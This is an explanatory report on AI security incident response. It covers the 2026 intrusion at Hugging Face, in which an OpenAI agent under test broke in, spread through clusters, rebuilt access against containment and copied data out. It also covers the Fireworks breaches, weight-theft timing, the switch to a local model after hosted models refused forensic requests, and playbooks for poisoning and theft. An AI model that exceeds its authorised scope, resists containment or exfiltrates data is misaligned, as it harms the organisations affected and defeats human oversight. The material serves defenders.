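Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and three kinds of alert each go off falsely on 1% of them every day. Staff would face about 300 false alerts a day. If the false alerts are independent, all three kinds should occur on the same machine on the same day only about once in 100 days, so that combination deserves immediate attention. A language model can also connect alerts from different machines when, for example, a key stolen from one appears on another.

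The security company Elastic lists four signs to watch for on machines that process untrusted data: a processing program starting a command line or a downloader, something collecting credentials, unusual use of those credentials, and a new program contacting an unfamiliar address. Elastic sells software that watches for these signs, but its list fits what happened at Hugging Face. Elastic also advises keeping these alerts on for approved AI agents, since an attacker's commands can run under a legitimate account.

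noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the recovered actions down by day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source-code systems |
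| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

On the Saturday, the intruder averaged one action every 11 seconds. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the first alerts reached responders too slowly that weekend.

Containment was difficult because the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The order of repairs matters against such an intruder, because if responders replace a key while the original flaw is still open, the intruder can read the new one. Hugging Face closed both flaws, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rebuilding from a trusted copy takes longer than deleting malicious programs, but it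 doesn't depend on finding them all.

Before it knew who the intruder was, the company also replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

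Hugging Face also had to find out whether anyone had altered its public models. A replaced weight file could carry a backdoor to everyone who downloaded it. Hash checks would reveal the replacement if the company had recorded the original hashes before the break-in and kept them where the intruder couldn't change them.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had verified its published packages and the images from which it builds servers. For public models, datasets and applications, it gave the weaker assurance that it had found no evidence of tampering. According to the later technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the intruder accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking test, and read some records about search queries; no other public models, datasets or packages were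 affected.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved logs from an outside machine that the intruder had used as its base. They matched the logs against the company's own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into about 6,280 groups. The real total may be higher, since the count covers only what they could recover.

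An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each action in the log would need almost 150 hours to read it all. Hugging Face gave the log to AI analysis agents, which put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and picked out addresses and other traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The intruder had encrypted many of its commands and split them into pieces, and a language model helped decipher most of them.

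The list of credentials was probably the most urgent result, because each one might still give an attacker access. A mistake by an analysis agent would also do the most harm in this list. A language model can overlook an entry or invent one, and an attacker could plant text in a log to mislead it. Responders can check a summary against the original records, but if they aren't sure the list is complete, they should replace more credentials than it contains. Hugging Face replaced credentials more widely, which gave it some protection against such errors.

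The intruder's odd behaviour complicated the analysis. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious while mapping out what it could do. According to Elastic, responders also saw the intruder repeat actions that had already worked and follow skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands. These actions could easily come from parallel copies of an agent that have lost track of what the others have done, though a human analyst might take some of them for deliberate decoys.

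Hugging Face thinks that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An automated attacker can try more routes and replace failed ones faster, and defenders have more evidence to read afterwards.

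### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models through their providers' interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. These safeguards' decisions are based mainly on the text of a request, and a forensic request contains the same commands and malicious code as an attack. The provider can't tell from the code alone whether someone asking what it does is defending a network or preparing to break into one.

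The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. This avoided the providers' filters and kept the evidence inside the company. The log referred to working credentials, and sending those to an outside host would have given them another place to leak from. Dragos's canary study later showed that this risk was realistic.

Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a capable local model before an incident, though it doesn't treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. This is a sensible answer to the refusals, but a company has to join before it needs help and must still send the evidence to an outside provider.

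A local model also needs suitable hardware. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a model with 27 billion weights would be good enough for a smaller organisation, and another replied that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Neither offered test results. A hospital could test a local model by giving it the log from an old or simulated break-in and checking whether it finds every key the attacker used.

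### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October 2026. Someone was using the company's internal credentials to read settings for customers' evaluation jobs, the automated tests that measure how well a model performs. These settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it announced that the intruder had reached some customers' datasets and models.

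The second intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach the Fireworks machines and run an unauthorised program on them.

| | First intrusion | Second intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Discovered 6 October | 24 October |
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials | An outside cloud provider |
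| What was exposed | Account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Internal Fireworks data, billing information, invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related data |

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the data stolen in the second breach. An anonymous source cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said it included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks says it doesn't store payment card numbers. It also found no effect on its main inference and training products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

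Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The buyers run prompts that are billed to the victim. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and $1 million in total at some organisations. Such thieves want working keys and may have little use for a model file. Fireworks gave no information about who carried out the second intrusion, and David points out that the company hasn't explained how the first intruder obtained credentials.

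### How the damage reached Fireworks' customers

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort conversations with its AI assistant by type. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks warned it on the evening of 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be invented test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks.

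That caution was justified. On 6 November Fireworks said that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed which files were affected, including transcripts of customers' conversations with the assistant. Notion notified the affected customers on 9 November and says the incident affected fewer than 1% of workspaces (customers' shared areas).

Deleting the data so early was risky because Notion might have needed it to work out whom to warn, but Fireworks could still supply the affected files. MiniMax took a similar risk when it deleted its recorded links.

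Notion describes most of the transcripts as "unattributable" because they carried no label with the writer's name or workspace. The missing label helps only if the conversation itself doesn't identify anyone. A hospital's letters, for example, would identify patients in the first few lines. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had typed into the assistant.

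At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, one key led to much wider access. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes the chain:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks. It opened a store of records from AI coding sessions, most of them from 2025.
2. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter other online services that Cursor's staff relied on.
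3. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. On 29 October, one stolen credential let the attacker place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in a store from which Cursor's users download add-ons.

The extension stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Yet the session records had exposed the credentials of fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. The number of people in a leaked file is therefore a poor guide to how serious the leak is, since a single working key can matter more than thousands of ordinary records.

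Cursor disabled the Fireworks key, rebuilt the add-on store and replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also switched off some services, going well beyond what the evidence required, which disrupted the product for a while. It last saw the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

Uber's case shows how little time a customer may have to respond. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. The next day, someone used valid credentials to read driver licence data in a cloud storage area that Uber had built for its supplier. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. Uber received a warning and cut the connection on 9 October, two days after the theft. In *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, Stan (2026) counts nearly 7,900 affected people in state filings made by mid-November. A warning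 on 6 October might have prevented the theft, if Uber had been ready to disconnect a supplier before knowing whether its own data was at risk.

Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their losses to Fireworks, but no public statement confirms that the same intruder was responsible for all three.

### Stealing a weight file

Someone could steal weights through similar break-ins, because model files sit on the same kinds of machines and behind the same kinds of credentials. Many copies of a model exist. Training produces a series of checkpoints. The finished weights go into central storage and backups, researchers make copies for experiments, and every group of servers that answers prompts loads its own. A customer who fine-tunes a model at an outside host has another copy there. The development machines at Fireworks' cloud provider are an example of a place that a company might guard less carefully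 than its main service.

Once an intruder can read the file, the remaining obstacle is its size. For a file of $S$ bytes and an outgoing connection of $b$ bits per second, the transfer time in seconds is

$$t = \frac{8S}{b},$$

because a byte contains eight bits. At one byte for each of its 671 billion weights, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, and a connection of one gigabit per second needs

$$t = \frac{8 \times 671 \times 10^9}{10^9} = 5{,}368 \text{ seconds},$$

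or about an hour and a half. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than six days.

| Model file | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, two bytes each | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 671 billion weights, one byte each | 671 GB | 1.5 hours | 6.2 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 336 GB | 45 minutes | 3.1 days |

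The intruder at Hugging Face spent about two and a half days inside. With transfers limited to 10 megabits per second, it could have copied around 270 GB, or 40% of the uncompressed file. Such a limit gives responders time to notice, but it helps the hospital much less, because an intruder could copy the hospital's small fine-tuned model in one night.

Such a limit is practical because answers are tiny compared with weights. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the text totals 16 megabits per second before network overhead. A developer can therefore set a low limit on machines that hold weights and investigate when traffic comes near it. Transfers between the developer's data centres need much more capacity, so they should use a separate route that outsiders can't reach.

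A patient thief can still send the file slowly or divide it among many machines. The limit may also be on the wrong connection. Cursor's attacker used a valid key to copy data from cloud storage, and weights stolen that way would not pass through the server that runs the model.

Encryption has a similar gap. It protects the data on a stolen disk, but most storage services automatically decrypt a file for any account with permission to read it. A thief with the right credential therefore receives readable weights. Secure enclaves can narrow this gap by releasing the decryption key only to approved inference software.

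Letting very few accounts read the whole weights file is probably the most useful measure. The program that answers prompts needs the weights, but customers, support staff and most researchers only need the answers. A developer can require a second person to approve any export, and can make each credential expire quickly and work only from a fixed network location. Cursor adopted the location limit with its suppliers where it could, so that a stolen key no longer works from anywhere. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and removed researchers' access to it. It also promised tighter control of access to weights, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

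### How secure are the weights now?

The best-known scale for this comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or attacking many targets at once |
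| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Companies have mostly aimed for the middle of this scale. When Anthropic tightened security around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and began to limit outgoing bandwidth. It was trying to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop the most capable states.

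The Fireworks break-ins suggest that some hosts were still below the third level in late 2026. If the company is right about the first intruder, a criminal group reached customers' models, which that level should prevent. This judgement is based on one outcome, not an audit, and applies only to the systems the group reached.

The Hugging Face intrusion raises doubts about RAND's levels, which are based on the assumption that a more ambitious operation needs more skilled people, money and time. An AI agent can try thousands of routes over a weekend, so persistence takes much less effort, and attackers who once belonged at the second level may now manage what used to take an organised group. A developer that met a given level in 2024 may no longer meet it with the same defences.

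There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing the complete weights of a leading closed model. The closest in these two cases is Fireworks' "incomplete models", which could mean unfinished training checkpoints or copies with parts missing. If a stolen file was a customer's version of a public model, the thief could fill some gaps from the original, though the result might work badly. Even part of a model fine-tuned on patients' letters could contain some of what the model had memorised.

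Earlier leaks came from people who had received the files legitimately. Meta's first LLaMA weights spread online in 2023 after the company shared them with researchers, and in 2024 Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Those leaks became known because someone published the files. A thief who wanted to use a model quietly would have no reason to publish it, and the owner would still have the original, so the owner might never discover the theft without records of who read the file and how much data left its network.

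## What an AI incident response plan should contain

Responders to the 2026 break-ins made several decisions under pressure that they could have made in advance. Hugging Face had to find a model that would analyse its logs, and Notion, before it knew that any customer data was involved, had to decide whether to cut off Fireworks. An incident response plan settles such questions, including who may switch a model off and what evidence the team needs before switching it back on.

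CoSAI's October 2025 framework covers every stage from preparation to review and includes six sample playbooks. It is a good checklist, but its playbook for poisoned training data stops once someone has found the poison, and it has no playbook for model theft.

Three other guides fill some of the gaps. The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues deals with computer systems in general and is strongest on authority and contracts. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, is more specific about inventories, severity and time limits. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, produced a guidebook in 2024. The slides *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarise that guidebook's advice.

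### The inventory

A team that hears about a poisoned dataset or a software flaw first has to find out which of its models are affected. OWASP recommends keeping a list of every model, dataset and piece of supporting software, and updating it whenever something changes. For the hospital's letter-summarising model, the entry would include:

- the version, the hash of the weight file and the location of every copy
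- the base model and its supplier
- each batch of training letters, with its source and the date it entered training
- the software that runs the model, with version numbers
- the databases the model searches and the tools it can call
- the accounts and keys that can reach any of these
- the model's owner, and the other systems that use its answers

With such a list, a company running SGLang could have found all its exposed servers within minutes of hearing about the flaw at NEAR AI. The last item is easy to forget. OWASP counts decisions based on a model's wrong answers as part of the damage, so a hospital whose model gave wrong doses for a week has to trace the patients as well as fix the model.

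### Who may switch the model off

Nelson and colleagues say the response policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. The guides differ on who should decide to take a model offline. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander (the person in charge of the response) is accountable for taking it offline, an engineer carries out the decision, the legal team advises and the communications team is told. OWASP leaves the decision to a "model governance lead", while Nelson and colleagues suggest that senior leaders may want to decide about critical services themselves.

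Any one of these could work, but a hospital that copied all three guides would put three people in charge of the same decision. The hospital could let the commander on duty disconnect the model for up to four hours without anyone's approval, and require a senior manager's approval for anything longer. The commander shouldn't have to wait for legal advice while the model is revealing patients' details.

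The plan also needs to list the responders, their deputies and their phone numbers, because an intrusion may happen outside working hours. OWASP suggests that an organisation with fewer than 200 employees form a team of five to seven people, some of them covering two roles.

### Logs and evidence

CoSAI recommends that the log of each request include the time, the account, the model version, the prompt, the answer, the documents the model retrieved and the tools it called. A session number links the records of different systems. The list of retrieved documents is especially useful because it can show whether a leaked detail came from a database the model searched or from the model's weights.

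These logs rarely take up enough storage to justify skipping them. If the hospital processes 10,000 letters a day, with 1,500 tokens of text per request and about four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 MB a day, or 5.4 GB over 90 days. Theft is a bigger problem, because the log is another copy of the patients' letters. CoSAI advises deciding at the design stage how long to keep such records.

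The hospital could log only an identifier and a hash for each retrieved document, which would keep much of the sensitive text out of the log. But if somebody later edits or deletes the document, the identifier and hash are not enough to recover the text the model received. The hospital would therefore need to keep old versions of its documents for as long as it keeps the log.

Some containment measures destroy evidence. Clearing an assistant's stored conversations, for example, may stop an attack but also erase the message that started it. CoSAI recommends copying the weights and the state of the search database before containment. When copying would take too long, the team can stop sending requests to the affected machine but leave it running and untouched, then make the copies. The team should record who handled each copy. Nelson and colleagues note that full legal procedures for handling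 evidence aren't necessary in every incident, but the team should consider early whether a prosecution is possible.

### Severity and time limits

The person who declares an incident often won't know whether anybody has attacked the system. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure predates ChatGPT and leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, so the share of attacks today may well be higher. Still, a plan should start from what people can observe, such as a stranger's phone number in a model's answer, and determine the cause later.

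OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on up to five kinds of impact and uses the highest score, so several mild scores can't hide a serious one. Scores of 2, 4, 1, 1 and 2 average only 2, but the incident counts as critical because of the 4. The team still has to score the right things. After the theft from Cursor, a plan should have the team assess what the stolen data gives access to, as well as how many people it describes.

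Severity then determines how quickly the team must act. For a critical incident, OWASP's example allows 15 minutes to start containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Starting containment within 15 minutes is realistic if someone on duty has the authority to turn the model off and a working switch to do it. But removing poisoned or memorised data from the weights within four hours is unrealistic, since Kramarz, at Cisco, estimates that even repeating the fine-tuning takes weeks. The hospital can therefore meet the eight-hour target only by restoring the service with a different model.

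Nelson and colleagues add that teams should prioritise incidents rather than handle them in the order they arrive. They suggest weighing factors such as how critical the affected system is and whether the organisation can recover.

### Containment

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so Brennen recommends writing a short-term containment plan for each system before it goes into use. The plan sets out what to do with the system until the cause is found. The hospital might switch to the base model, which lacks the hospital's fine-tuning, or have doctors write the summaries themselves. Either option needs a trial run before an emergency.

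CoSAI matches the measures to the type of system. If a model searches documents, the team quarantines the suspect source. If it stores earlier conversations, the team isolates the session and resets the memory. If the system is an agent, the team switches off its tools.

In an abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containing an agent means limiting what it is authorised to do, because separating parts of the network is no longer enough. This makes sense, since an agent with a valid key to the hospital's email could send letters out over a permitted connection. Responders could stop it by revoking the key, but not by blocking unfamiliar connections.

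One of CoSAI's suggestions could make a leak worse. For a basic language model, it lists lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ of a token becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the correct next digit of a memorised phone number has a probability of 60% at $T = 1$, and one wrong digit has the other 40%. Halving the temperature raises the correct digit's probability to about 69%. Lower temperatures may help with erratic answers, but they make a memorised detail more likely to appear when it is already the model's first choice.

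Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long each measure should last. An emergency workaround might expire within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Expiry dates are useful for output filters, which can otherwise become a permanent substitute for a repair. Nelson and colleagues also discuss letting an intruder continue in an isolated environment to gather evidence, but they warn that the delay can be dangerous and say the legal department should review the idea first. A hospital would rarely have good reason to wait while real letters were at risk.

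### Recovery, communication and review

A backup may contain the same fault as the system it replaces, so Nelson and colleagues advise checking the backup before use and the restored system before it goes online. CoSAI also advises trying to repeat the original attack, returning the system to service in stages and monitoring it more closely afterwards. The hospital could begin with one department's letters and have a doctor compare every summary with the original.

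OWASP recommends a second communication channel outside the organisation's own systems, such as Signal, because an intruder may be able to read the company's email. It also recommends a single spokesperson for public statements. CoSAI recommends writing message templates in advance and having the right people approve them.

CoSAI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of the end of the incident. The review is meant to correct the system and the plan without blaming anyone. Each improvement needs an owner and a deadline, or the next team will probably find the same gap.

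### The poisoning playbook

CoSAI writes its playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that security software can read and partly carry out. The playbook for poisoned training data has only two actions:

1. A program scans the training data for anomalies in the labels or changes in the overall pattern of the data. The sample sets the alarm threshold at an anomaly score of 0.85.
2. A person compares the flagged examples with known signs of poisoning, such as backdoor patterns, and judges how likely poisoning is.

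The playbook has no further steps after the review, whatever the reviewer finds. It also suits small, labelled datasets much better than large collections of web text. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean examples and a reviewer spends a minute on each. The hospital's 10,000 sample answers would produce 100 false alarms, which take less than two hours to review. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, which would produce about 1.5 million false alarms, or roughly 13 years of full-time work. Web text also usually has no labels to check.

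CoSAI's playbook for Poison-RAG, an attack that puts misleading tags on items in a search index, goes further. The team removes the suspect item from the index, alerts the people who maintain the tags, has them correct the tags, rebuilds the index and records the incident. With similar steps and some of the framework's general advice, a team could continue the training-data playbook like this:

3. If the reviewer finds poisoning likely, the incident commander replaces the model with a version from before the suspect data and stops all training on that source.
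4. The team copies the weights, checkpoints, training data and training records before anyone cleans them.
5. It uses the inventory to find other models that trained on the same source, including models that learned from the suspect model's answers.
6. It removes the whole source and retrains from a checkpoint that predates it.
7. It tests the new model on normal work and, if it knows the trigger, on the trigger and reworded versions of it.
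8. The commander approves a gradual return to service, and the team records how the source got past the original checks.

A team can also start this playbook at the third step, because a user's report of strange behaviour may be the first sign of an incident.

The other five playbooks, which do include a response, need some work before a company can automate them. Their type is given as "incident-response", which isn't one of the eight CACAO playbook types that CoSAI lists in the same document. They also use "decision" steps for branching, while the listed format uses "if" or "switch". People can read the playbooks easily, but software that follows the standard strictly may reject them.

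### Poisoning, theft and breach compared

CoSAI lists model theft as a type of incident and suggests having a playbook for stolen models and data, but its sample library doesn't contain one, so the theft column below combines OWASP's advice with companies' responses in documented cases. OWASP recommends stopping large outgoing transfers of model files and slowing accounts that send unusual numbers of queries. Anthropic closed groups of coordinated accounts, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after researchers recovered a layer of their models, and Cursor restricted its suppliers' keys to known locations. None of these companies was recovering from the confirmed theft of a complete model, so this column has the least evidence behind it.

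| | Poisoning | Model theft | Data breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs | Behaviour changes after new training data, or an odd phrase changes the answers | An unfamiliar account reads the weight file, outgoing traffic jumps, or many accounts send similar prompts | Someone uses a canary, a key works from a strange address, or an answer contains another customer's details |
| Evidence to save | Weights, checkpoints, training data with its sources, suspicious prompts and the exact answers | File-access records, network traffic, and the queries and payment details of suspect accounts | Access logs, prompts and answers, and a list of every file and key within the intruder's reach |
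| Containment | Return to an earlier version and stop training on the suspect source | Stop the transfer and revoke the key, or close the linked accounts and limit queries | Revoke exposed keys, disconnect the affected system or supplier, and stop the model if its answers leak |
| Repair | Retrain from a clean checkpoint without the source | Close the way in, let fewer accounts read the weights, and remove interface features that helped the copier | Fix the flaw, then issue new keys and rebuild the machines; retrain if the model memorised the records |
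| Test for reopening | Training records exclude the source, and any known trigger has no effect | Old keys fail, a trial export of a dummy file sets off an alert, and known copying methods fail | Old keys fail, one customer can't reach another's test records, and planted details don't appear in answers |

Several columns can apply to one incident. For example, if someone steals a model that the hospital fine-tuned on letters, those letters may also have been breached. Repairs made after a theft protect only the next version of the model.

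### A worked exercise: one report, three possible causes

Suppose a company fine-tunes one model on letters from twelve hospitals and rents it to all of them. A doctor at hospital A finds a stranger's name, phone number and test result in one of the model's summaries, and thinks the patient is from hospital B. The model may have leaked a record it memorised or retrieved, somebody may have poisoned it, or an intruder may have used stolen credentials. The times and findings below are invented.

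In the Google presentation *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The problem the doctor reported could be either, so the company needs both its security staff and its model engineers from the start.

**At 9:00,** the company records the exact answer, the time and the session number. It asks the doctor not to forward the summary or try the prompt again. Exposed patient data scores 4, so the incident is critical.

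**At 9:15**, the commander stops all requests to the fine-tuned model and switches the hospitals to the base model, with document search turned off. This stops further leaks from the fine-tuned weights or the search database, whatever the cause. It doesn't stop an intruder with a working key, so the team also blocks exports of training data and starts replacing administrators' keys, without deleting anything.

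**10:00.** Hospital B confirms through a secure channel that the phone number and test result belong to one of its patients. This rules out an invented patient. The legal team can start preparing notifications before the cause is known.

**11:00.** The logs show that the doctor's prompt contained nothing from hospital B, and that the model retrieved no documents from there and called no tools. The search server's log matches. Unless somebody has altered both logs, this answer did not come from a search with the wrong permissions.

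**12:00.** The weight file matches a hash that the company recorded at release and stored separately, so nobody has replaced the file since then. The access logs show no unfamiliar account adding to the training data, but someone used a key to read it from an unknown address six days earlier. Reading the data can't have changed the model, but it may be a separate breach, so the team revokes the key and keeps investigating.

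**14:00.** Engineers run the doctor's prompt 200 times on an isolated copy of the model, with search turned off. The patient's phone number appears six times. The copy has no access to hospital B's records, so the number must come from the weights. If it had never appeared, that would have been weaker evidence. A detail that appears in 1% of answers still has a

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

chance of never appearing in 200 attempts.

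**16:00.** The phone number is in twenty of the training letters. All twenty match originals at hospital B, so it's unlikely that anyone planted copies of the number. An earlier version of the model, from before the two most recent batches of letters, outputs the number five times in 200 attempts, so the leak doesn't depend on those batches.

**17:00.** Ordinary memorisation is now the best explanation, and it fits Noor and colleagues' finding that details repeated twenty times often leak. The team doesn't know who used the key and hasn't ruled out poison in older data, which could have made the model more likely to reveal the number. The commander keeps the fine-tuned model offline and treats all twelve hospitals' training letters as possibly exposed.

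Different findings would have suggested other causes. If hospital B's letter had been among the retrieved documents, the team would have checked permissions and might not have needed to retrain. If the latest version had been the only one to reveal the number, the team would have mainly suspected the newest letters and the people who supplied them. A changed weight file would have pointed to an intruder, because ordinary memorisation can't alter a finished file.

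Microsoft warns that an AI incident may result from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, user context and retrieved documents, and that an investigation may never isolate a single defect. The company can still fix the problems it has confirmed. It can remove repeated personal details from the letters and fine-tune again, adding some invented patients whose details recur as often as the real patients' details did. If the new model reveals an invented patient's phone number, it isn't ready to return to service.

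### What the provider and its customer each do

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's basic reliability and safety, the servers that run it and its standard safeguards. Customers are responsible for prompts, the material they add to them, filters in their own applications, legal compliance and incident detection. This division is a reasonable start, but customers can't detect an intruder on a provider's server except through canaries or similar techniques. The table shows a more detailed division of the work.

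| Task | Model's provider | Company using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records access to weights, servers and stored data | Records prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls in its own application |
| Detection | Looks for intruders and for patterns across customers | Looks for wrong or leaked answers and misuse of its own keys |
| Containment | Withdraws a faulty version and closes stolen accounts | Disconnects its application and replaces its keys |
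| Investigation | Identifies the version that ran and the data an intruder could reach | Supplies exact prompts and answers, and checks its own permissions |
| Repair | Restores or retrains the model | Corrects its documents, instructions and filters |
| Reopening | Confirms the repair in writing | Tests the model on its own work before reconnecting |

The letter-summarising company in the exercise would belong in both columns, because it provides a model to the hospitals and gets its base model from another developer. The hospitals may have no contract with that developer, so the company has to pass questions and warnings between them.

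Nelson and colleagues advise specifying in the contract who is responsible for what, including whether the provider may shut down a service without asking. Fireworks' customers also had reason to want early warnings, so a useful clause would require the provider to report misuse of its credentials before it knows whose data the intruder read. Some warnings would prove unnecessary, and a hospital that disconnected after each one would need a fallback that was adequate for a day or two.

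Customers also need a way to notice if a provider changes the model without telling them. OWASP suggests regularly sending a fixed set of test prompts and looking for shifts in the answers. An ordinary update can also cause a shift, so customers should ask the provider about it but treat it as weak evidence of an attack. OWASP advises customers to ask the provider for a written closing statement after an incident and to check the provider's repair independently.

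### How much testing the plans have had

Four of the five case studies in CoSAI's framework are research attacks. They show that an attack can work, but they don't measure whether a team following the playbook would notice it, contain it or recover. The framework puts imagined or experimental scenarios under the heading "Real World Cases". In one, a medical AI assistant recommends treatment for bad reasons that an attacker planted in its memory. This would make a good exercise, but it doesn't show how quickly a hospital would find the planted memory.

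The framework's introduction gives a success rate of at least 80% for AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or database. The table below it gives at least 82% for retrieving the planted material and at least 63% for the complete attack. The 63% figure is more relevant to a responder, who mainly needs to know how often the agent does something harmful.

The fifth case, the Capital One breach of 2019, was real but had little to do with AI. A former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a badly configured firewall to get temporary credentials, then copied data on more than 106 million people. Capital One had logs of the activity but no alert, and learned of the breach from an outsider. The company had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework, so the case is better evidence for testing alerts than for writing a longer plan.

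OWASP describes some real AI failures, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Users taught it to write racist messages in 2016, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. These short accounts show that a kill switch is useful, but they don't compare different responses.

Guidance on AI incident response is still changing. NIST has proposed two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would cover how to respond to AI misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety.

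Brennen says few organisations are prepared for AI failures, but gives no figures. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing exercises, including one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussions of this kind, along with practical drills in containment and recovery.

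A discussion can reveal that two people both think they have the authority to stop the model, or that neither does, but it can't show whether the switch works. To test that, the hospital could run a drill without warning the response team. It could plant an invented patient's details in a test copy of its model, have a doctor report them, and time each step until the copy is offline. Repeating the drill on a weekend would also test the deputies and the phone numbers.

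## Who must be told, and how quickly

By 10:00 in the exercise, the company knew that it had shown a doctor at one hospital the details of another hospital's patient. In the EU, the patient's hospital would probably have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. The rules are much weaker for the other kinds of incident. If a developer loses the weights of a leading model and there is no known harm, it doesn't have to report the loss in California. Developers that signed a voluntary EU code have promised to report such a loss within five days. A developer that finds a backdoor before releasing a model usually doesn't have to tell anyone.

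### Personal data

The breach rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply when a security failure leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It may send the authority what it knows first and the rest later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

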